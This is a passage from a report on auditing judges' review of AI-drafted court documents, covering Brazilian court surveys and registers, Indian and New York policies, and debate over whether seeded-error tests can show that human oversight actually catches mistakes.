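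Court data will rarely be this clear. Los Angeles court attorneys spend four minutes on a default judgment, which allows some real checking, yet judgments with major defects still got through. An auditor who finds a fast approval should also look for earlier checks before drawing conclusions. A clerk may already have checked the whole batch, whereas at Cigna nobody had examined the patients' files before the doctors signed.

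Reviewers can also easily fake their times once they know that someone checks them. If the court sets a minimum of five minutes, it will probably see many reviews that last just over five minutes. Times are more useful for choosing which records to read than for grading reviewers.

### What courts and auditors have published

Few audits of judicial AI have been published, and none of the courts discussed here is known to have published a seeded-error test of its reviewers. Brazil has published the most information about its systems, but the information comes from surveys of courts rather than inspections of review records.

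#### Brazil

Brazil's resolution requires the national committee on judicial AI to publish a yearly report that includes the results of audits. Neither a report of this kind nor any audit under the resolution appears to be public. Individual courts have internal auditors, who may have examined AI systems separately.

In its November 2025 survey, the CNJ asked courts whether they automatically record the use of generative AI in rulings and other judicial acts. Eighteen of the 51 courts answered that the question did not apply to them. Of the other 33, 16 had an automatic record for audit, four were building one and 13 had no specific record. An auditor could therefore have tried to match AI labels with review entries in about half of the courts where the question applied.

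In response to a more general survey question about system logs, 21 courts reported having complete and auditable logs, 16 had partial ones, five were developing them and nine had none. Technology staff completed 78% of the forms. The people who run a log are well placed to describe it but have an interest in calling it complete.

CNJ's *Mapeamento de Projetos e Iniciativas de Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025) covers 157 individual projects. The resolution requires courts to register AI systems in Sinapses, the council's platform, including those still in development. The survey found this:

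| Question about the project | Projects |
|---|---|
| Already in Sinapses | 51 |
| Court plans to register it soon | 42 |
| Court does not intend to register it | 21 |
| Court considers it fully compliant with the resolution | 56 |
| Court has not yet assessed compliance | 61 |
| Performance report available to the public | 13 |
| Performance report for internal use only | 53 |
| Algorithmic impact assessment among its documents | 2 |

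Courts classed only six projects as high-risk, although 56 projects generate text such as drafts, orders and judgments. Some of the lower classifications are probably right, since many drafts are routine. But the risk class determines how much auditing a system gets, and courts make the initial classification themselves. One project was listed as "medium risk", which isn't one of the resolution's classes.

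The council's figures differ between documents. The survey report lists 51 projects in Sinapses, while the CNJ committee's minutes for 5 December 2025 list 55. The share of courts without a store of prompts is 44% in the minutes and 33% in the survey of courts. These differences are small and may have innocent explanations, such as late answers, but an auditor would want to know which figures are right.

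These figures are a year old, and courts had until March 2026 to adapt existing projects, so many may have improved since. The committee itself noted low engagement with Sinapses in its minutes and proposed a "Sinapses 2.0", which would collect information about systems that courts had built, bought or shared, and about how each court governs AI. Courts would update it continuously, so the council would no longer need yearly surveys. The project already had staff and a budget. Queiroz confirms that automatic internal registration of generative AI remained compulsory after a 2026 amendment to the resolution.

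A better register would make audits easier to plan, but it would still list only systems. To check how carefully judges review drafts, an auditor would need access to individual cases in each court.

#### Kerala and India's draft

An auditor could sample the entries that Kerala's policy requires, but it is unclear whether the High Court has inspected any. In a simple first inspection, the court could draw 300 entries at random, count how many contain only a stock phrase, and compare a few dozen transcripts with the recordings.

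The draft regulations of the Supreme Court of India would require courts to audit their AI systems at least once a year and publish a summary of the results. The audits would be done "in-house", and courts could not share source code or datasets with a private entity for an audit outside court premises. This would protect confidential data, but a small AI secretariat may have few people who can examine a model and are independent of those who approved it. Another court's secretariat could do the audit on the premises, if the final rules allow it.

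#### New York

The prompts that New York's courts retain would be useful to an auditor. Williams studied the state's rules, policies, bar reports and training materials on AI, but he did not inspect any prompts or reviews, so his paper is not an audit of what judges do.

Williams found that these documents repeatedly call for evidence that does not exist, such as error rates for particular legal tasks, and prescribe training, checklists, approval procedures and human review instead. He calls this a category error, because showing that people followed a procedure doesn't show that the procedure catches mistakes. New York's court policy, for example, requires AI training for the whole workforce, but there is no body of evidence on how often a given tool fails at a given task.

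In Withers v. City of Aberdeen, which Williams cites, a lawyer filed documents with invented material even though the law firm's written policy required independent verification of AI output. The policy did not specify how much verification the tool and task required. Courts that tell judges only to "review" a draft leave much the same gap.

Williams would measure how often reviewers accept a tool's correct output and how often they catch its incorrect output, to see whether they rely on it appropriately. A test that mixes clean drafts with drafts containing planted errors provides both rates.

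He works for the New York courts, and his criticism is persuasive as an account of their documents, but process records are still useful. He reports that a sitting New York judge considers draft histories, metadata and prompt logs the only evidence currently available to courts. Courts need those records to investigate a particular case, even if they also need tests to find out how reliable their reviews are.

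#### Audit offices

National audit offices have examined algorithms elsewhere in the justice system. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit reviewed nine algorithms used by the Dutch government, checking matters such as governance, data, privacy and IT security. Six did not meet its basic requirements, including a police system for predicting where crimes were likely to happen. The review shows that outsiders can audit sensitive systems, but a similar audit of a court's system would not measure how many bad drafts its judges approve.

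### Do records turn review into form-filling?

Ben Green, who ran one of the experiments on algorithmic advice described earlier, makes the strongest case against relying on human review. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee such systems. He argues that the policies assume people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, although research suggests that people often can't, and that they follow bad advice and reject good advice.

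If Green is right, a rule requiring human review can do harm. A government can adopt a faulty tool and reassure the public that a person checks every result. When something goes wrong, people blame that person instead of the officials who chose the tool or the company that built it. Green would make agencies justify using an algorithm before adopting it and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then examine the proposal and reject it.

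Detailed records could make this problem worse. A file with times, names and reasons looks more convincing than a bare signature, even when the reviewer noticed nothing. Staff also respond to what the court enforces. In Amazonas, people risk discipline for omitting a declaration, which gives them a strong reason to submit one but no extra reason to read the draft carefully.

Forms also take time that people could spend checking. If each entry takes three minutes to type, 20,000 orders a year will take 1,000 hours. Auditing 300 records takes about 150 hours. A seeded-error test with 50 files, at 20 minutes per file, adds about 17 hours of review, plus the time to prepare the files. A court that has to choose would learn more by letting software fill in most of the record and spending some of the saved time on tests.

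The best reply to Green is that a seeded-error test measures whether reviewers catch errors, while a court that only collects their signatures has to assume they can. The test can also supply the evidence that Green wants governments to produce before they rely on human oversight, provided the court runs it on mock files before adopting the tool.

This reply works only if the court is willing to act on a bad result. Suppose reviewers catch nearly every fake citation but only half of the missing precedents, and a larger test confirms this. The court could require independent research in cases where a missing precedent might change the outcome, then test the reviewers again. If they still miss too many, it should stop using the tool for those cases. If it instead keeps the tool and just adds another box to the form, Green's criticism applies in full.

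Testing also can't resolve every objection Green raises. Even if reviewers caught 95% of planted errors in a system that predicts reoffending, people could still reasonably object to sentencing anyone based on its predictions. Judges and legislators have to decide whether to allow such sentencing before a court buys the software.
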